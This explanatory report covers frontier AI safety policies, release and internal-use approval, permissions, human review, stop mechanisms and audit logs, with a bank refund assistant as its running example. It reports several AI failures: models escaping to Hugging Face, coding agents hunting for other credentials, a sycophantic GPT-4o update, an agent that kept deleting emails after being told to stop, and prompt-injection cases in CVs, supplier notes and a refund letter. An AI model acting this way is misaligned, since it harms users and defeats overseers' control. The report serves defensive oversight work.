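Anthropic's largest change concerns what it does if it cannot make a model safe enough. In May 2025, Anthropic still described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks acceptable. The February 2026 version separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer promises to follow the industry-wide recommendations on its own. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen.

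Anthropic's remaining commitments to delay depend mostly on its competitors. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead in building a model that can automate AI research, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It can stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If its competitors can all make such arguments for their own models, Anthropic will delay until its protections are at least as good as theirs. In other situations, it says only that it would strongly consider a pause.

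Anthropic must now also publish a risk report every three to six months, stating how much risk remains after safeguards and why the benefits justify it. If it departs from a safeguard described in one report, it generally has to disclose this in the next. In April 2026 the Trust gained the power to request an outside review of a report and to approve the reviewer. The July version requires Anthropic to disclose each redaction in the public report, but it no longer entitles all regular staff to the full text, requiring only that at least 200 employees have access.

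OpenAI's early changes loosened its release rules, though perhaps by less than the risk labels suggest. Its first framework (OpenAI, 2023) ruled out releasing any model that scored above "medium" risk. According to Fortune (2025), the April 2025 version allowed the release of "high risk" models with suitable precautions, and even of a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The 2023 score measured the risk left after safeguards, whereas the 2025 levels describe what the model can do before them, so a "high" model with good protection might have passed under both versions. The allowance for rivals' releases is a real loosening. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk and now handles political manipulation through its terms of service.

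Google DeepMind's framework has become more detailed over time. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 update, welcomes the new capability levels and a stricter security standard. Its main criticisms are that the new governance section is thin and that the framework still depends on internal judgement.

GovAI thinks Anthropic was right to be honest about its constraints instead of retaining commitments it would not follow, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. That risk seems hard to avoid, because an unconditional promise to stop can force a company to prepare only as long as its staff believe the company would keep the promise.

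### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI went through most of these steps with Astra in four weeks. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that on 6 August 2026, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyberattack ability. It had previously rated its models no higher than High. OpenAI then paused internal work on Astra that lacked stricter controls, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. It also began monitoring every agentic use of the model, including in training. Automated monitors read the model's written reasoning and alerted security staff, who could interrupt the model.

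On 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, the first it had given, in *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company released the model two days later with much stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. With only two days between the formal rating and the release, OpenAI must have prepared the protections while still assessing the model.

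OpenAI was right to act on a risk it could not rule out, because it would have lost the chance to protect development if it had waited for certainty. The threshold is vague, though, since OpenAI does not say how many well-protected systems count as "many". The rating was also based on a framework that OpenAI had decided to rewrite. Constantin reports that, sixteen days before the release, OpenAI had said the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI's published safety results, including those on prompt injection, let outsiders judge some of the remaining risks but do not show how much risk OpenAI would have accepted.

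### Approval for internal use

A decision just before public release comes too late for some risks. Developers' employees use new models for months beforehand to write code, run experiments and help build the next model. Testers may also switch safeguards off to find out what a model can do without them. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July were running with reduced safeguards for this reason, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

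Approving a model for internal use requires answering different questions from approving it for release. Even if the public never sees the model, it may have access to research code, other models and the tests that will determine whether it is safe. Anthropic's policy includes the possibility that a model could manipulate how its successors are trained. The person who approves a test needs to know which safeguards are off, what the model could reach if its isolation failed, and who is monitoring the test.

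OpenAI's safeguards failed partly because they depended on an estimate of the model's ability. Constantin reports that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped, because the company had underestimated what it could do. A threshold based on estimated ability gives no protection when the estimate is too low, so the approver should also consider what the model can access. OpenAI has since made monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring checks the model's internal activity at every token, or piece of text, and aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. It adds about 20% to the computing cost, which gives managers under pressure a reason to seek exemptions.

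By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* had set out separate protections for research, internal deployment and public deployment. OpenAI now monitors all internal uses that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The company also wants structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats full safety cases as an aspiration because new abilities keep emerging, which makes AI harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

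Anthropic's policy relies more on explanation afterwards. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of concluding that an internal model poses research or sabotage risks significantly greater than those it has already analysed in public. It may reach that conclusion some time after it starts using the model. In its next risk report, it must also consider whether the decision to use the model still looks reasonable.

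In late November 2026 Anthropic introduced a delay on a trial basis. For the first 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants regulators to require 60 to 90 days, but thinks that even two weeks prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor. The rule's main advantage is that it applies whatever the tests find, so it still holds if they underestimate the model.

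### Whether developers keep their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) is the most systematic study of compliance, though it covers an older set of promises. Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani turned eight commitments from 2023 into a detailed scoring scheme and applied it to 16 companies, using only what the companies had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. The average for protecting models against theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on it. A company that protects its models well but publishes nothing about it would also score zero, so the study is better evidence of what companies disclose than of what they do. Undisclosed safeguards are still of limited use for accountability, because nobody outside the company can ask whether they work.

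Many frameworks also commit developers to less than their existence suggests. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found accountability arrangements and rules for updates in the policies of 12 developers, but conditions for halting development plans in only eight. A developer whose policy lacks such conditions can comply with it fully without ever halting development.

Developers sometimes assess their own work. In February 2026, Anthropic set itself the goal of finding ways past its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October, almost three months early. Unlike many corporate pledges, the goal was specific enough to fail, but Anthropic both chose it and judged the result.

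Critics argue that a company that sets its own thresholds can move them whenever they become inconvenient. Anthropic and OpenAI have both weakened commitments as their models approached or passed the abilities the companies had worried about, which gives the critics some support. Anthropic has to publish a new version of its policy by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may have no time to object beforehand.

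Defenders reply, with some justification, that publication at least lets outsiders see the change and judge the company's reasoning. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of its revisions. Publication also allowed METR to examine part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR concluded that the evidence did not adequately support the company's claim of very low risk, although it agreed with the claim on other grounds.

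The strength of this reply depends on how precisely the developer writes its commitments. Anyone can check whether a risk report appeared within six months, but whether Anthropic has a "strong argument" for safety is a matter of opinion, and Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what good risk assessment requires. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that the document commits OpenAI to little because it doesn't say how confident OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. Published thresholds make a company easier to question, but they will not stop a launch that its leaders are determined to make. To prevent such a launch, someone else must have the power to refuse it, or the company must stand to lose more by breaking the commitment than by keeping it.

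### Change control for deployers

A deployer's approval can go out of date even if the deployer changes nothing, because the developer may update the model. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the same programming problems to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The share of answers that would run as written fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the later version put formatting marks around the code. These marks could break an application that passed the answers straight to another program, though a person would hardly notice them.

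*Change control* is a procedure for deciding which changes need testing and approval before they go live. At the bank, four kinds of change matter most.

| Change | What might go wrong | Check before it goes live |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The assistant interprets the refund rules more generously | Run the full test set on the old and new versions |
| Reworded system prompt | A request to sound warmer leads it to promise refunds | Repeat the tests on refunds and complaints |
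| New data source | An old price list or a planted instruction enters its answers | Check who can edit the source, and test questions that use it |
| New tool | The power to change addresses lets a fraudster redirect a bank card | Make a new release decision |

The head of customer service may be free to reword the assistant's instructions without asking the risk team, but should still have to run the tests. Small edits can have unexpected effects, and people may not think of a prompt as software because it is so easy to edit.

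*Version pinning* means telling the developer's service to use one dated version of a model instead of the newest. It lets the bank choose when to change, but only until the developer retires that version. The documents, tools and filters around the model can still change. Pinning also delays security improvements. For example, a bank that stayed on GPT-5.6 Sol would go without Astra's better resistance to prompt injection. The bank should therefore use the time to test the new version, and not treat the old one as permanently safe.

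Repeat tests can miss rare failures. If a new version mishandles one conversation in 2,000, a test of 300 conversations has an 86% chance of finding nothing. A *staged rollout* gives the new version to a small share of customers first. After 6,000 conversations, there is about a 95% chance that at least one has gone wrong, although someone still has to notice it. The bank should decide in advance which results will stop the expansion, and keep the old model, instructions and settings ready in case it needs to return to the previous version (a *rollback*). A rollback restores the assistant's earlier behaviour but does not recover refunds the assistant has already paid.

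A harmful update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, passed both kinds of check in April 2025. The new version, which OpenAI released on 25 April, flattered users excessively. OpenAI said the following week that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, which raised concerns about mental health. The tests before launch had looked good, and a trial with a small number of users suggested that they liked the new version. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and relied on the favourable results. It began rolling the update back on 28 April.

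The trial was a poor safeguard against flattery, because people often like being flattered. OpenAI then changed its approval rules. It said it would explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch, and would treat problems with honesty, reliability or personality as grounds for blocking one, even when the usual measurements looked good. Testers' concerns could therefore hold up a launch without figures to support them. OpenAI also planned to add tests for flattery and to let volunteers try some new versions before everyone else.

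## Permissions, human approval and the power to stop

An organisation approves an agent for release as a whole, but the agent may then take thousands of actions a day, most of which nobody considered individually when approving it. The organisation can still restrict what the agent's accounts can do, require a person's approval for risky actions, and give someone the power to stop the agent partway through a task.

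Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made a general case for such controls in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (October 2026). He argued that companies should treat AI models as *insider risks*, a term security staff use for people whose access would let them do serious damage through malice, by mistake or because an outsider has taken over their account. Nadella does not assume that models are malicious. He wants the controls on a model's access to be outside the model, where it cannot bypass or tamper with them.

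Microsoft sells software for managing identities and access, so it stands to gain if companies take this advice. The comparison between agents and employees also has limits, but the differences are reasons to restrict agents more tightly. The threat of dismissal or prosecution can deter a bank employee but not software, and an agent may run as hundreds of copies through the night.

### Permissions

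An agent should have its own account. Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, reports that Nadella told a banking audience in Sydney that every agent needs its own identity, permissions and audit trail, just as an employee does. If a bank's assistant logged in as the head of customer service, it could do everything that person can, and the records would attribute its actions to them. The bank also couldn't cut off the assistant without locking out the head of customer service.

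The bank should keep other accounts' passwords and digital keys out of the agent's reach too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. One agent hit a login error and began searching the computer for other keys that might work. Another uploaded an engineer's access key to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic thinks the agents were trying to help and took more initiative than their users wanted.

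*Least privilege* means giving an account only the access that its task requires. The bank might set the following limits for its assistant.

| Permission | Limit | Who grants it | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read account records | Only the signed-in customer's, until the conversation ends | Manager responsible for customer data | Privacy team |
| Start refunds | £200 each, five per account, £2,000 a day in total | Finance manager, with the risk team's agreement | Internal audit |
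| Send messages | Only to the customer's registered address | Head of customer service | Security team |
| Change an address | The assistant prepares the request and an employee completes it | Manager responsible for customer data | Security team |

The daily total limits the loss from a fraudster who controls several accounts. The last row is an example of *separation of duties*, meaning that no single account can complete a risky transaction. For the same reason, the assistant should not be able to approve its own requests or edit its own limits. A second agent helps less as the approver if both run on the same model, because the same planted instruction may fool both. Nadella recommends that no model be responsible for verifying its own work.

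The person accountable for the money or data should grant access to it, rather than the system's owner, who can request access but has an interest in getting too much. Neely compares this to how a company treats a brilliant analyst, who does not get signing rights over its treasury account just for being brilliant. Each permission should expire on a set date unless someone renews it. Whoever reviews the renewal can then compare what the system is allowed to do with what it has done, and remove unused permissions.

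Broad permission rules are easier to write but harder to enforce. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes software that uses a language model to sort an agent's tools by their consequences, such as spending money or deleting something. A user can then write "never delete" once and have the rule apply to every tool. In simulations of such bans, the software failed to block 14% of the tools in the banned category and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. It relied on descriptions written by the tools' makers, who could falsify them. The bank should therefore put its refund limits in the payment system itself, where software can enforce a fixed list of forbidden actions exactly.

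Fixed limits still miss harm that builds up over several permitted steps. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. An instruction planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are permitted, but the report contains the invoice data the user wanted to withhold. Software that traces where each file's contents came from can catch some of these cases. For the rest, organisations usually rely on a person to approve the action.

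### Matching approval to risk

Asking a person to approve every action wastes attention on harmless ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends letting routine, reversible actions run automatically, telling the user about medium-risk ones, and making the agent wait for approval before anything irreversible, costly or otherwise high-risk. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) adds a list of actions that the agent may never take. At the bank, the assistant could look up a fee without telling anyone and make a £20 refund with a note to the service team. It would need an employee's approval to refund £150 to an account opened last week, and it would not be allowed to close an account.

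The *Guide* also suggests that software could learn these levels from the user's behaviour, for example by no longer asking about web searches if the user always approves them. This may be fine for web searches but is a poor general rule. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews with software practitioners and a survey, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Software that learned from such approvals would stop asking for permission even though the user had not come to trust it more.

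Many users grant such permissions themselves. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that 62% of users had at some point turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for commands to the operating system. According to The Decoder, new users of Claude Code approve all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files. Weak human review was a contributing factor in 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had set the agent to run without asking. Users who don't grant these permissions could face hundreds of prompts in a session.

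### How often people catch errors

In the largest experiment on approval prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

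The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer at work. Anthropic was also making the case for replacing these prompts with an automated check. The decline over a session may partly reflect paid participants getting bored, though employees get bored too. Anthropic also reports that ordinary users approve 97% of permission prompts, but most of those commands are probably safe, so this figure alone does not show carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests they do object when a question is worth considering.

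People outside software did better in Yan's experiment, but they still allowed many overreaching actions. The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, such as handling email and booking travel. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who had to approve or reject every action allowed 40% of these. Another group first wrote rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing whether the assistant could do each always, never or only with permission. They required permission in 114 of their 140 rules, but when asked about an overreaching action, they approved it 67% of the time. Overall, this group allowed about 60% of the overreaching actions.

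Writing rules in advance therefore protected people only when they were willing to choose "never". Yan added some participants to the rule-writing group after the initial random assignment, which slightly weakens the comparison. Participants in every group reported feeling in control.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) also found that confidence was a poor guide to whether programmers had caught a defect. In the study, 36 programmers completed tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect that the available tests did not reveal. They fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Finding and fixing a defect takes time, so this difference does not prove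 that a slower review would have found more.

A recent failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task whose tests had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These groups are very small, but the pattern matters for agents that are usually right, because their reviewers will most often have just seen a series of correct results.

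Deliberate deception is even harder to notice. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 participants realistic tasks with agents that an attacker had compromised, such as a recruitment assistant that followed instructions hidden in a CV. Only 8.6% noticed anything wrong. Technical experts sometimes did worse than others, apparently because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its output.

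In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of people supervising agents that operate websites, participants often passively accepted what the agent did, but they almost always checked its work when it explicitly asked them to confirm something, such as an order. People probably pay more attention to an occasional request at an obviously important moment than to one of many routine prompts.

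The tasks in these experiments differ too much to give a general rate at which people catch errors. A deployer can measure its own rate by occasionally placing a harmful request in the reviewers' queue, with the action disabled, and recording how many reviewers refuse it. Reviewers should know that these tests take place, but not when.

### What a reviewer needs

Better information helps. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to each approve or refuse 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

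| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence of approving | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

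The last screen quoted the user's original restriction, named the exact file and recipient, and explained in a sentence or two how earlier steps related to the request. Reviewers could open the evidence behind this explanation. Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The further gain from organising that information is uncertain, since Hossain and colleagues' adjusted estimate of 7.9 percentage points has a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The two fuller screens each failed in 7 of 30 cases where the violation depended on a connection across several steps.

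An approval should apply only to the action the reviewer saw. If the agent changes the recipient or the amount afterwards, the software should require a new approval.

Reviewers also need time and competence. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. To review refunds, the bank should therefore choose someone who understands fraud over someone who merely uses chatbots a lot.

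A "deny" button alone does not give reviewers the authority to refuse. If the bank measures reviewers by the number of requests they clear, or makes them justify refusals but not approvals, it encourages them to approve. A refusal also has to cover the purpose of the action, not only the method. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* worried that an agent might find another way to do what they had just refused. Sometimes the alternative is harmless, but if the reviewer objected to sharing a document at all, the refusal should rule out every way of sharing it.

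### How sorting changes the result

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. One employee reviews every action and catches 30% of the harmful ones, so seven get through. In an eight-hour day, the employee has about 29 seconds for each action, which is less than the median time Hossain and colleagues' volunteers took with either of the fuller screens.

The organisation then uses software to rank the actions by risk and sends only the riskiest 50 to the employee, who now has almost ten minutes for each. If these 50 include 8 of the 10 harmful actions, and the employee catches 90% of those 8, an average of 0.8 harmful actions get through review. The other 2 harmful actions, which nobody reviewed, also get through, so the average total is 2.8.

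If there are H harmful actions, the sorting sends a share s of them to the reviewer, and the reviewer catches a share c of those, then H × (1 − s × c) harmful actions get through. With c fixed at 90%, that number depends heavily on the sorting.

| Harmful actions among the 50 reviewed | Harmful actions that get through |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 7.3 |
| 0.5 on average (random selection) | 9.55 |

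Reviewing 50 actions is better than reviewing all 1,000 only if the sorting finds more than a third of the harmful ones. The calculation also treats all harm as equal. If the software ranks actions by the size of a payment, the two harmful ones it misses may be small refunds, which hardly matter, or leaks of customer data, which involve no payment. An attacker who learns how the ranking works can also design a harmful action to look routine.

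The organisation can look for such gaps by checking a random sample of the actions it would not otherwise review. If 2 of the other 950 actions are harmful each day, a daily sample of 20 has about a 4% chance of including at least one. Over 30 days, the chance rises to about 72%. The check will therefore reveal a persistent weakness eventually, but it will seldom stop a particular harmful action.

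Software can also decide whether to approve an action. In Claude Code's *auto mode*, a separate model checks proposed actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's own systems. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. In Anthropic's study, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). Adding the human testers' judgement would have caught only 6 more.

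Auto mode did worse in an earlier Anthropic test, where it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. It also blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checking model had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. For a deployer with thousands of routine actions, the automated check is probably better than a tired employee, and it leaves the employee more time for the few actions that need judgement.

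### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union legally requires human oversight of *high-risk* AI systems, which include many of those used to select job applicants or assess whether someone can repay a loan. A system that scored the bank's loan applicants would therefore be high-risk, but the bank's refund assistant probably would not. Article 14 of the AI Act requires *providers*, the firms that develop such systems and put them on the market, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used. A provider can build them into the system or specify what the deployer has to do.

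| What the person overseeing the system must be able to do | Example for loan scoring |
|---|---|
| Understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves abnormally | Know that its tests included few self-employed applicants |
| Remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output | Assess some applications before seeing the score |
| Interpret its output correctly | Know that a score of 70 does not mean a 70% chance of repayment |
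| Disregard, override or reverse its output | Approve a loan despite a low score |
| Intervene or stop it so that it halts in a safe state | Suspend scoring and send applications to staff |

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 generally also requires two qualified people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Some policing and border uses are exempt from this second requirement.

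Chaturvedi and colleagues say the high-risk duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. That was the date in the Act's original timetable, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of these duties.

These requirements cover most of what the experiments suggest reviewers need, except that Article 14 sets no minimum for how many errors they must catch. Making people aware of automation bias may also achieve little, because Li and colleagues found that participants who knew about the risks of AI often failed to protect themselves. Even if a provider designs the required controls and trains the overseers, they might still approve most of the system's mistakes.

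### When oversight protects the system

Ben Green, a US scholar of technology policy, thinks that rules requiring human oversight of algorithms can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people cannot provide the oversight most of these policies require. He thinks the promise of a human check makes officials and the public more comfortable with a flawed system than they should be, and moves responsibility from the agency that chose the system to the employee who uses it. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public reviews and approves its plan.

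Green was writing about government decisions before the current generation of agents, but the newer experiments support his doubts about what human reviewers can do. They give less support to the idea that oversight is hopeless, since people made much better decisions with Hossain and colleagues' fuller screens. Green's argument is strongest where an organisation would not have used a system without a human reviewer. In that case, the evidence for the release decision should include a measurement of how well the reviewer catches errors. If the bank has never measured this, the risk team should treat the reviewer as an unproven safeguard.

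The reviewer can also end up taking the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the system and its makers. She calls this a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel led the operators to think it was shut. The light showed only that a signal to close the valve had been sent. The operators reduced the flow of cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. Early accounts focused on the operators' mistakes. An approval screen can similarly mislead an employee if it shows that a recipient is permitted but not what the attached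 file contains.

At the bank, an employee who approves 1,000 actions a day will eventually approve a fraud, and the approval will be recorded under their name. Before blaming them, the bank should ask whether they could see what was wrong, had time to look, and could have refused without being penalised. If not, the manager who designed the job is more responsible. If the employee could have done all this but approved everything without reading it, they bear some of the blame.

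### The power to stop

Even a good reviewer will miss some actions, so someone must be able to stop an agent that is already doing damage. Yan describes a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox. When she told it to stop, the model received her order as just more text to interpret, and the agent kept going.

In September 2026, Microsoft AI released a 37-page draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for public consultation (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, described it as a constitution of sorts for the company's future models (Reuters, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*). The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task (THE Journal, September 2026,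 *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*). Microsoft's models would have to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. The company had not yet used the draft in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

A model that accepts shutdown is safer than one that resists, but training cannot guarantee that it will accept every time, so a second safeguard is necessary. Nadella's essay proposes an emergency brake outside the model that lets an authorised person pause or shut it down mid-task. The most reliable way to do this is to cut off what the agent depends on. The bank's staff could disable the assistant's account, block its access to the payment system, cancel any queued actions and end the program. They need to do this for every copy of the assistant and any other agents it has started.

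Stopping the assistant halfway through a task can cause problems. If it has paid a refund but not recorded it, whoever takes over may pay it again. The bank should decide in advance how the assistant can stop safely, for example by finishing or reversing the current payment and starting no more. But if the assistant is leaking customer data, staff should cut it off at once and sort out the unfinished work later.

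The bank should let more people stop the assistant than restart it. Any reviewer or security employee on duty should be able to pause it without asking a manager, and the bank should not punish anyone who does so in good faith and turns out to be wrong. Restarting it should require the consent of both the system's owner and the risk team, because the owner will be under pressure to resume service. The staff on duty also need written conditions for stopping, because early warnings are easy to misjudge, as OpenAI's staff found before the Hugging Face break-in.

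Some stops can be automatic. In auto mode, Claude Code halts and asks the user for a decision after the checking model blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. If there is no user to ask, it ends the program. Repeated blocks may mean that the check is too strict or that the agent keeps trying to do something it shouldn't.

People who have never practised stopping a system may make a failure worse. In August 2012, faulty software at the US trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later found that staff trying to fix the problem had removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which increased the number of bad orders. The firm had no adequate procedure for responding and lost more than $460 million.

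The bank could rehearse a stop by having the assistant start making wrongful refunds on test accounts at a time staff do not expect. The organisers would record when somebody noticed, when that person ordered the stop, and when the assistant took its last action. An assistant that takes 1,000 actions in an eight-hour day would take about 21 more during a ten-minute delay. The bank should hold some of these exercises at night or with the usual manager absent, and repeat them whenever the assistant gains a new tool. It should also practise running customer service without the assistant for a day, since staff will hesitate to stop a system if they have no other way to do its work.

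## Records that show what a system did and who decided

After staff stop an agent, someone has to find out what it did and whose decisions allowed it. That person may be an internal auditor, a regulator or a customer's lawyer, and probably saw none of it happen, so they depend on what the organisation recorded at the time.

### What to record

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists five things an auditor needs to establish about an action: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with the rules, who was responsible and whether the evidence is trustworthy. An ordinary *log*, the list of events that software writes automatically, mostly covers what happened. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose recording people's decisions in the same timeline as these events. Each approval or exception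 would have its own entry, with the name of the person who made it, their reasons and any conditions. They write that this information is often scattered across configuration files, release tools and email threads.

Suppose the bank's assistant refunds £150 to a week-old account, and two months later the fraud team finds that the claim was false. A good record might contain these entries.

| Time | Entry | What an outsider can learn from it |
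|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | The customer's account number, message and uploaded letter | Who asked for the refund, and what text the assistant received |
| 09:14:03 | Versions of the model, system prompt and filter, with the number of the release decision | Which system was running, and who had approved it |
| 09:14:06 | The refund policy that the assistant retrieved, with its version | Which rules the assistant had to work from |
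| 09:14:09 | A request to refund £250, which the payment system refuses | The £200 limit was in force and worked |
| 09:14:12 | A request to refund £150, which the payment system holds because the account is new | The assistant tried again with a smaller amount |
| 09:21:40 | Approval by a named employee, with a copy of the screen | Who agreed, and what they could see |
| 09:21:41 | Confirmation of the payment | The money left the bank |

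The letter contained a hidden instruction for the assistant to lower the amount until a refund went through. The employee's screen showed only the request for £150. The release decision from June shows that the risk team allowed refunds to new accounts on condition that the screen displayed any refused attempts. A change record from August names the manager who removed that display to simplify the screen. Without these records, the bank would have only a payment with the employee's name on it, and the employee would probably get the blame.

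If a log lacks a single field, an auditor may be unable to check a rule, however long the log is. Nian and colleagues distinguish three possible results of checking a rule against a record: the system complied, it broke the rule, or the question is undecidable. To check that every refund to a new account had prior approval, an auditor needs the age of the account and the times of the approval and the payment. If the software never records approvals, the question is undecidable for every such refund. Before launch, the bank should therefore list the facts needed to check each of its rules and confirm that the log includes them. The log should also show when a refund needed no approval, since an empty field could instead mean that the software failed to record one.

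### Working out the cause

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts investigation methods from aviation and other safety-critical fields. It separates the causes of incidents into three kinds and matches each to the information an investigator needs.

| Kind of cause | What it covers | Example from the refund | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and methods, the system prompt, and the software around the model | The software passed hidden text to the model unchecked | System prompt, logs from the surrounding software, technical documents, history of changes |
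| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information the agent received | The letter contained a planted instruction | User's messages, outside documents, tool versions, access and errors |
| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly | The model treated the letter's text as an order | The model's written reasoning, outputs and actions |

Records of the model's reasoning, its actions and the times of events can help explain an incident's system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. Cognitive errors are visible faults in the agent's behaviour, and the term does not imply a human-like mind. System and contextual factors lead to these errors, so an incident usually has several causes, which different firms can fix. For example, the integrator could strip hidden text from uploads, and the developer could train the model to ignore it.

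Old versions of the system prompt are particularly easy to lose because people overwrite them. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company could trace this to a change in the system prompt only because it knew what had changed.

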